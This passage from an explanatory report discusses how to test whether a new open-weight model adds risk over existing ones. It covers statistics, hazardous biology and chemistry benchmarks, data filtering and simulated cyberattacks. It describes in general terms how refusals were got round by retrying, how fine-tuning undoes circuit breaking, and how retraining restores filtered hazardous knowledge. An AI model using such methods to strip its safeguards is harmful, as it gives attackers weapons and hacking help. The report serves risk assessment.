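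CAISI hosted both models itself, and it cautions that its results may differ from those on servers run by Z.ai, DeepSeek or another company. Self-hosting lets an assessor know exactly which version it is testing, but assessors can't do it before the developer publishes the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

Safeguards can also distort a capability test, because a refusal looks like a failure. V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short cyber tasks, mainly those involving reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got round this. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American closed models with their external filters switched off, but left refusal training in place in every model. Rival developers usually can't get unfiltered versions. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported 84.5% on CyberGym,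 a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The significance of that lead depends partly on whether the American models' filters were on. Retraining only one of two models to remove its refusals would also distort the comparison.

### Equal effort, not identical settings

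Evaluators can treat two models alike and still give them different instructions. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. V4 Pro's mathematics scores in the same table match those CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so V4 Pro apparently took the tests without that prompt. On the Stanford problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 and V4 Pro scored 95.7. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored around 88 to 93, below V4 Pro.

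CAISI was right to use the prompt, since an attacker can copy it from the model's download page. The fair rule is to put equal effort into getting the best out of each model, using no more time and money than the stated attacker could spend. UK AISI made no special effort to do this with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and thinks it slightly underestimated both. The rule is easiest to break when the developer runs the comparison, because a developer who wants to show that its release adds nothing has a reason to work harder on the model that is already available than on its own.

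### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 on GPQA Diamond and V4 Pro scored 90.4, a difference that is not statistically significant. A one-point gap would be unsurprising if the models were equal, and equally unsurprising if one were three points better. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, points out that a non-significant result is consistent both with equality and with too little data. A developer who relied on such results could claim parity with almost any model by asking both models only ten questions.

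Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The assessor starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least some margin Δ and looks for evidence against it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the new model is better by Δ or more and another against the possibility that it is worse by Δ or more. If *d* is the measured difference and *s* its standard error, both tests succeed at the 5% level when

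d − 1.645*s* > −Δ and d + 1.645*s* < Δ

The two left-hand sides are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, so the models count as equivalent if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a paper on audio software, uses this form of the rule.

On GPQA Diamond the standard errors are 2.0 and 2.1, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9. The interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 2.9, which runs from −3.8 to 5.8. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are therefore equal within 10 points but not within 5. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 is 2.1 points behind with a standard error of 7.0. The interval runs from −13.7 to 9.5, so CAISI's data do not show that the models are equal even within 10 points.

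The same calculation works for every test on which CAISI published a score and a standard error for both models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference | 90% interval | Smallest margin that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.9 to 3.9 | 3.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | −0.9 | −4.0 to 2.2 | 4.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 2.1 | −0.6 to 4.8 | 4.8 |
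| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 1.0 | −3.8 to 5.8 | 5.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 1.7 | −4.0 to 7.4 | 7.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 1.0 | −6.2 to 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | −2.1 | −13.7 to 9.5 | 13.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 7 | none | none |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | none | none | none |

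The last column follows a suggestion in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which reports the tightest margin its data support so that readers don't have to trust a margin chosen for them. A reader who would accept an eight-point difference can see which rows pass. The intervals for the mathematics tests are approximate because the scores are close to 100.

No row shows a significant difference, and the measured gap is at most 2.1 points on the seven tests with a full result, which is about as close as benchmark parity gets. The evidence for equality is strongest in school mathematics. But the two hacking tests, which would matter most to an attacker, are the only ones without a usable comparison. UK AISI gave both models its own short cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro matched the older Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 also got further in long simulated attacks.

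PortBench also shows that two models may fail an equivalence test mainly because the test is imprecise. With a standard error of 7.0, even two models with identical scores would have an interval from −11.6 to 11.6, so no result could have met a 10-point margin. On GPQA Diamond, the models could meet a 5-point margin only by scoring within about a quarter of a point of each other. An assessor can check whether a margin is achievable before running the test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested for equivalence within 2 points on a set of 1,037 law-school admission questions, but not on a set of 77, because it was too small.

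If V4 Pro is already available and the release decision depends on whether GLM-5.2 would add danger, only the upper end of the interval matters, because it shows how much better GLM-5.2 might be. The upper end of the PortBench interval is 9.5, so the data support the claim that GLM-5.2 is less than 10 points better at this kind of programming. That support is thin, because the upper end rises to 11.7 with the stricter 95% interval that the engineering guide recommends.

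### Comparing the answers question by question

The calculations so far treat the two models' errors as unrelated, but both models answered the same questions, and many questions are easy or hard for both. Comparing them one question at a time removes this shared variation. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. Suppose, to invent some counts that fit the scores, that both models got 171 right and 9 wrong, GLM-5.2 alone got 10 right and V4 Pro alone got 8. Only the 18 questions on which they disagree say anything about which model is better. If *b* and *c* are the shares that only one of the models got right, the standard error of the difference is

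√[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

If one model alone is right on 10 of the 198 questions and the other alone on 8, the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 2.1, and the interval shrinks to between −2.5 and 4.5. That would be enough to count the models as equal within 5 points without adding questions. Pairing helps more when the models agree more often. If their errors were unrelated, two models with these scores would disagree on about 33 questions, and pairing would gain nothing. CAISI's tables contain only totals, so readers cannot do this calculation. Publishing each model's result on each question, or sharing it privately where the questions are secret, would make the same tests considerably more informative.

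The question-by-question results also matter because an attacker can download both models and use whichever works. In the invented counts, GLM-5.2 is only one point better overall but solves ten questions that V4 Pro does not. If these were hacking tasks, releasing GLM-5.2 would let attackers complete ten more of them. Some of the ten would be luck, and repeated runs would show how many. Such differences are plausible, since UK AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks even as their averages rise. An assessor of marginal risk should therefore count the tasks that only the new model solves, as well as the net difference.

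### Setting the margin from the harm

Published margins usually reflect the needs of a particular study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because that is negligible next to the 30 to 48 point gap between its two groups of models. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, uses 10 points to match the width of its difficulty bands. Four of its models did significantly better in one language than the other, by up to 4.8 points, and still count as equivalent. Both margins are reasonable for their purpose, but neither is based on how much extra harm is tolerable.

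To base the margin on harm, the assessor has to start with the attack and work back to the test. Alder, the model from the earlier example, gets each of thirty steps right 95% of the time and so completes 21% of its intrusions. If the assessor decides that releasing Birch may add at most 5 points to that figure, Birch may complete about 26%. That corresponds to 95.7% on each step, so the margin on a single step is 0.7 points. A 5-point margin on a single step would admit a model that never fails, even though it might sound cautious.

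Showing that two models are within a small margin of each other takes many trials. Even if Alder and Birch had identical success rates, the assessor would need about 5,800 trials of each model to show that they were within 0.7 points on single steps. Testing whole intrusions against the 5-point margin would take about 365 runs of each, whereas UK AISI ran ten per model. At UK AISI's estimated prices, 365 runs would cost about $16,800 with GLM-5.2 and $430 with V4 Pro. A company about to release a model of that size could afford this, though the computing time might be harder to find.

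Assessors can get by with fewer trials if they test more where the result is uncertain and stop where it is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that removed 57 to 97% of the planned trials in a typical evaluation. The method is designed to be more cautious with weak models, whose rare successes matter most. Assessors have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who keeps checking the interval and stops as soon as it fits inside the margin will conclude too often that the models are equal.

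If nobody knows how a test score translates into successful attacks, the assessor can't derive a margin this way and should say so. The smallest margin that the data support is still worth reporting, but calling the models "equivalent" on that basis would claim too much.

### Price and hardware as part of the result

Lee and Brumley limit each run by turns rather than dollars because prices vary tenfold between developers, and a spending limit would penalise models whose developers charge more. This makes sense for measuring ability, but an attacker's budget is in dollars.

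Giving both models the same number of runs could hide the cheaper model's advantage. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. (The same attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.) The price of one GLM-5.2 run would therefore cover 38 runs of V4 Pro, nearly four times as many as UK AISI made. A model that succeeds on 5% of its runs has a 60% chance of failing every time in ten runs, but an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 38.

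UK AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The two pairs may have solved different tasks, so the costs of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are not directly comparable, although the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain the roughly twentyfold difference between them.

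All these figures depend on caching, which lets a server reuse its earlier work when an agent rereads its history. At the prices CAISI recorded in May 2026, 100 million input tokens on V4 Pro cost $1.45 if all were cached and $174 if none were. UK AISI's $1.19 is lower than either, presumably because prices had fallen by July. Lee and Brumley got cache rates of about 99% when they connected directly to developers and zero when they went through an intermediary. The loss of caching doubled the cost of a run without changing the scores. UK AISI based its estimates on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, and it warns that real costs may differ.

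Advertised prices are for hosted services, which may monitor their users. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring needs their own hardware, or rented machines that nobody inspects. This is a serious obstacle for the largest models. The copy of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters posted with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or 1.6 terabytes. That is already less than five bits per parameter, so rounding the weights further would save little space. The Dell edition of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists one compatible machine, the XE9780, a data-centre server with eight Nvidia B300 chips that together hold a little over 2 terabytes. The weights alone would fill 21 older 80-gigabyte chips, and running the model would take more memory still.

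A state laboratory or a well-funded criminal group could obtain such a server, and the two extortionists could perhaps rent one for a few days. If they can't, they can use Kimi K3 only through a hosted service. When assessing the risk from them, an assessor should then compare a new model that runs on one graphics card with other models that also do. A small model could score well below Kimi K3 on every test and still be the most capable one they can run privately.

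## Comparing knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons

A person making a biological or chemical weapon needs certain facts, the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and enough practical skill to do the laboratory work. A model could help with any of these, and each needs a different test. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recall facts. Troubleshooting questions describe a laboratory procedure that failed or contains a mistake, and ask what is wrong. Researchers have to give a model to people and watch them work to find out whether it helps in the laboratory. These trials are slow and expensive, so claims of parity mostly rest on the written tests.

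None of the nine tests in CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro targets weapons-relevant biology or chemistry, so the models' nearly equal scores on seven of them are little evidence of whether they would be equally useful to someone working with a virus. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives more detailed results for slightly older models. It compares Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter coding model whose weights Meta published, with gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, three open-weight models from 2025.

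### Recalling facts

Meta tested recall with WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues compared with general ability. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, each with four possible answers. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless in itself.

A model can do fairly well on WMDP without knowing much. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, discovered. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks the longest answer to the rest. Its score is then

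score = k + 0.46 × (1 − k)

Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and CWM 78.1%. Under this crude assumption, they know about 75% and 59% of the answers, so an 8-point gap in score corresponds to a 15-point gap in knowledge. To address this problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

Scores in the high eighties also leave little room to tell strong models apart. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed tests of this kind using item response theory, the method behind CAISI's ability scores. They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter more for real-world risk.

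### Finding out what went wrong

The Virology Capabilities Test, by the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. More than one answer to a question can be right, which makes guessing less useful. Meta used the 101 questions that don't need an image. SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and on molecular biology have a similar format. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) that would make the experiment fail. Meta's own BioProtocol Proxy has 400 multiple-choice questions about protocols for harmless organisms that resemble dangerous ones.

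The scores below are percentages from Meta's report. The last column applies the equivalence calculation used earlier for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

| Test | Experts | gpt-oss | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | CWM | gpt-oss minus Maverick (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | none given | 86.3 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 78.1 | −0.1 (−2.3 to 2.1) |
| WMDP, chemistry | none given | 73.3 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 64.6 | −3.2 (−8.2 to 1.8) |
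| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.0 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 13.4 (4.1 to 22.7) |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.0 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 8.7 (−1.6 to 19.0) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 32.7 | 5.6 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| BioLP-Bench | none given | 25.0 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| BioProtocol Proxy | none given | 50.3 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 4.3 (−1.4 to 10.0) |

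On the biology part of WMDP, gpt-oss and Maverick score within 2.3 points of each other, which would satisfy quite a strict margin. On BioLP-Bench, however, gpt-oss finds over 50% more mistakes than Maverick. It also leads on virology troubleshooting. The interval around the difference between their scores on that test, which is the relevant one for comparing them, excludes zero, although their separate 95% intervals overlap (32.4 to 49.0 for gpt-oss and 19.9 to 34.7 for Maverick).

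One likely reason is that gpt-oss, unlike Maverick, reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning helps more with diagnosing a failed experiment than with recalling a fact. The format of the test matters too. BioLP-Bench and the BioProtocol Proxy both test whether a model can spot errors in protocols, but gpt-oss scores twice as high as Qwen3-Coder on the first and about the same on the second. In BioLP-Bench the model must find the error itself, while the BioProtocol Proxy is multiple choice. Someone working in a lab has no options to choose from, so the open-ended format is closer to the help an attacker would want.

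Meta gives nine biology and chemistry scores as numbers, and gpt-oss beats CWM on all of them. An attacker who could already download gpt-oss would therefore have had little reason to want CWM for help with biological or chemical weapons. This case for releasing CWM did not depend on parity, and it is much safer than an argument based on a tie on one benchmark. It holds for the attacker Meta had in mind, who isn't an expert in developing models. Because Meta assumed this kind of attacker, it did not retrain any of the four models to remove refusals or add skills.

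OpenAI had made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, the strongest open-weight rivals of the time. One test was ProtocolQA, in which models have to work out how to correct published protocols that have had a step altered or removed. OpenAI replaced the original multiple-choice answers with short written ones. An expert at the 80th percentile gets 54% right, and gpt-oss scored lower than that even after extra training on finding errors.

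Published protocols may appear in a model's training data, so OpenAI also built TroubleshootingBench from unpublished ones. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves, introduced an error into a step and described what would happen. Many of the errors concern physical technique that written instructions tend to skip, such as how to break up a piece of tissue. After checking, OpenAI kept 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol to set a baseline, and the models answered the same 52 questions.

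On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one rival open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was significantly better than its competitors. That test has only 52 questions, so a lead must be large to be detectable, and it was the test models were least likely to have seen before. Wallace and colleagues still judged the overall marginal risk to be minimal, and one test is not enough to overturn that judgment. But the lead belongs in a hazard profile because it concerns laboratory technique, which some attackers lack.

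Expert baselines also show how quickly such tests become outdated. On UK AISI's private troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. By late 2025, the best models' scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms, or about 83% where experts scored 44%. On AISI's questions about photographs, such as those of bacterial colonies in a dish, no model beat the experts until mid-2025. Two models can both score above the experts, or both below, and still differ widely, so comparing each with experts does not establish parity between them.

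### Chemistry

Chemistry has fewer established tests than biology. According to *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a paper by a company that automates chemical synthesis, no chemistry benchmark is universally accepted. The company had an interest in finding a gap because it was introducing its own benchmark, but Meta's report is consistent with the claim. Meta ran several biology tests but only one chemistry test, the multiple-choice questions in WMDP.

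DualChem, a private set of 600 questions that Scale AI built with CAISI and announced in October 2026, addresses part of this gap. The questions cover molecule design, synthesis procedures and information management, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored roughly 67%.

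DualChem is also just large enough to show that two equal models score within 5 points of each other. If both score 50% on 600 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points and the 90% interval is plus or minus 4.8. The 101 virology questions are far too few to show this. But Scale gave FedScoop only averages, without scores for individual models or an expert baseline, so it isn't yet possible to tell whether any particular pair of open-weight models is equally capable in chemistry.

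### Equal general scores, different training data

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses trillions of tokens of text. O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a developer removes a subject from that text, as Alder's developer did with virology. They trained several models from scratch, keeping the design and amount of text the same but removing different material.

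Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To choose what to remove, the researchers had another AI model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to the biology questions in WMDP. Their strictest filter deleted any document containing at least two of those terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and deleted only those it judged hazardous, about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

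The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, using 53 of its 57 subjects and excluding the biological ones. They also used tests of common sense and reading. Filtering barely changed scores on these tests, but knowledge of the filtered subject fell sharply. In one version of the test on that subject, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, so it cannot use tricks like choosing the longest. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. The filtered and unfiltered models thus had benchmark parity, and only a test of the filtered subject could show the difference between them.

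The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker would, by training the filtered models further on the hazardous-biology documents that had supplied the key terms. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

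Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which many attackers could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and a collection aimed at a real weapon might need rarer expertise. So the filter might stop a novice who can rent a computer but has no useful documents, and only delay a state laboratory that already has documents and experts.

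Supplying the information in the prompt undoes much of the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of 1,000 biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models performed well when given the summary, because filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

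How much that matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could also read it without a model, which limits what the model adds. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or may not understand it, and would get more help from a model that already knows the subject than from one that has to be given the right text. A comparison of two models should therefore test each with and without a search tool, since a gap in recall may shrink or disappear once both can look things up.

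These models were weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP, and none had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The experiment also tested knowledge only through multiple-choice questions. It shows that filtering can make two models with equal general scores differ in hazardous knowledge, but not whether it does so in models that people use.

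### Why halving the biology data made no visible difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that cutting biology data from pretraining may not make a model worse at biology. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets in the model's pretraining to about half their usual size. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that scored about the same on general tests such as GPQA and AIME but was trained without the same cut. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better at biology. But after they gave both models the same training to stop them refusing, gpt-oss did as well at biology as its general scores predicted.

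The most likely explanation is that halving the material on a subject is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in 40 documents, discarding half of them still leaves about 20 for the model to learn from, while a filter that catches 99% leaves less than one on average. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little, so they lost harmless science along with the hazardous kind. OpenAI also ran the data for gpt-oss through a filter for weapons-related content built for the earlier GPT-4o. If o4-mini's data went through a similar filter, the comparison would measure only the effect of the halving.

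The two models may also have differed in size, in the rest of their training data and in how much OpenAI trained them to reason, and any of these differences could have made up for lost biology knowledge. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained differed almost only in the filter, so their result is better evidence of the filter's effect. The gpt-oss comparison is closer to practice because it involves capable models that reason before answering. Such models can work out some answers they never memorised, which helps more with troubleshooting questions than with questions about isolated facts.

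Extra biology data made so little difference to o4-mini that Wallace and colleagues think an attacker might gain little by giving more of it to gpt-oss. They also acknowledge that restoring the documents their weapons filter removed could raise the model's abilities beyond what they measured.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) supports the finding that thorough filtering works, though it tested models that, unlike gpt-oss, learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The models ranged from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones tended to lose more of their ability to predict viral proteins. This is evidence against the idea that size alone protected gpt-oss, although a protein model can't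 make up for missing data by reasoning in words.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by also training a model to predict medical text poorly. They added steps for this between ordinary training steps on filtered text. For a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. They measured how well the model predicted the words of medical papers, which does not directly test whether it could diagnose a failed experiment.

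The largest model in these filtering experiments so far has 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times as big. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the choice of training data as an open problem, and AISI considers it unclear how precisely filtering can target harmful abilities. The gpt-oss result is another reason to test the finished model, whatever data its developer reports removing.

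### From test scores to the laboratory bench

Even a large and well-measured difference in test scores matters only if it changes what people can do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks that could be done at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

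AISI found a similar effect when it asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people using leading models as for people using the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with AI models or with the internet alone. Their tasks stood in for the steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

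The trial had nine successes in total, so it could have missed a substantial effect. The completion rate with models was 0.8 times the rate without them, but a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

A secondary analysis pooled the individual tasks, which gave it many more successes to analyze. It estimated that novices were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with models as without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the lower end, models would have reduced the novices' successes by about a quarter, and at the upper end they would have more than doubled them. If the chance of success rose 1.4-fold on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.7-fold, which is still inside the interval for the whole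 sequence.

Nonetheless, the fourfold gains on written tasks in the computer-based studies did not lead to a visible gain in finished laboratory work. This may be partly because novices don't get all the help a model could give them. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with the same kind of help. Obstacles such as unsteady technique and contaminated samples may also persist even when the advice is good. AISI reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation does not show that the model caused their success, because more motivated participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

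The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about the open-weight models of 2026. Later models are stronger, and people have had more practice using them. The trial also tested only novices. Trained biologists would struggle less with technique and might gain more from a good diagnosis, so the null result is weak evidence that a 2026 model would not help virologists in a state laboratory.

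Hong and colleagues also did not compare one model with another, which a parity claim requires. A direct comparison would be hard to carry out. If about 6% of novices succeed with either model, showing that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other would take about 760 people per model, by the same calculation used for simulated intrusions. Fewer people could be enough if the trial recorded how many steps each person completed, since far more people complete some steps than all of them.

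Without such a trial, the written tests are better at ruling out extra danger than at measuring it. If a new model does no better than one already available on recall, open-ended troubleshooting and questions about images, with equal retraining and the same search tools, there is little reason to expect it to be more helpful in the laboratory. A better result would show a difference in knowledge, but the effect on real attacks could range from none to a several-fold increase.

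## Comparing skill at long cyberattacks

Assessors can simulate a whole cyberattack because it happens entirely on computers, but they can only approximate a biological attack, which also involves laboratory work. To test a model's skill at cyberattacks, they build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and see whether the model breaks into it. They also set narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program.

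Models usually do better on narrow tasks than on whole attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, solved all 22 of one set of single-objective challenges but only 7 of 11 long scenarios. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), an older collection of tests, found a similar drop, from about 70% on security knowledge to 20–40% in multi-step contests against an opponent. The size of the drop can differ between models, so two models that score the same on narrow tasks may not be equally good at whole attacks.

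### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

The Alder and Birch calculation also applies to UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps. A model that completes each step with probability *p* finishes the attack with probability *p*³², and on average it completes *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² steps before its first failure.

| Success rate on each step | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 32 |
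|---|---|---|
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 93% | 12.0 | 10% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |

The five-point gap between 98% and 93% on single steps becomes a 42-point gap over the whole attack.

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the model gets no retries. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the steps of The Last Ones are largely sequential but differ in how much work they take. In practice, a model can also retry a step until it runs out of tokens. If the 93% model had one extra try at each step, and its failures were pure chance, its success rate per step would rise to 99.5% and it would finish 85% of its attacks.

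Failures can also be concentrated on a single step that needs a skill the model lacks. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on 31 steps and 13% of the time on the remaining one. It would complete about 10% of its attacks, as would the model that succeeds 93% of the time on every step. But an attacker who could do the hard step by hand would raise the first model's completion rate to about 73%, while the same help would hardly change the second model's. Two models with equal completion rates may therefore be equally useful to a novice even if one is much more useful to a skilled attacker.

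### GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on both kinds of test

In July 2026, AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow tasks and on ranges. The 70 narrow tasks covered areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need to solve them: 18 for technical people with little security background, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task.

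On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. The gap between the two open models is larger than the one-month difference in their lags, because V4 Pro came out in April and GLM-5.2 in June. The closed models they matched were released about three months apart.

These matches are approximate. Each model made 350 attempts, five at each of 70 tasks. If two models both succeeded half the time and every attempt were independent, the 90% interval for the difference in their success rates would be about plus or minus 6 points. Repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome, so the true interval is wider, up to plus or minus 14 points if all five attempts at a task always have the same outcome. GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterparts at all four difficulty levels,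 but the expert level had only eight tasks.

The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 Pro and was not among the leading models even then. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

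| | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |

Both open models compare less well with closed models on the range, and the drop is larger for V4 Pro. Suppose Z.ai had defended releasing GLM-5.2 on the grounds that V4 Pro was already available. The two models' near tie on general benchmarks would have supported that argument, but the narrow cyber tasks suggest a modest difference between them, and the range suggests a larger one. The size of the difference on the range is uncertain, because AISI has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and treats the range results as weaker evidence.

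### Weak planning or missing skill

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it got stuck. AISI cautions that a model that stalls like this may have lacked the cyber skill for that step, or may have been unable to keep planning and acting coherently over such a long task.

The reason a model stalls during an attack affects how easily an attacker could fix the problem. A better scaffold may make up for poor planning, and someone with programming experience can write or download one. Teaching a model a missing skill generally means retraining it, which requires suitable data. An assessor could help separate the two causes by starting a fresh run at the step where the model stalled, with the earlier steps already complete. If the model then completes the step, it probably already had the skill.

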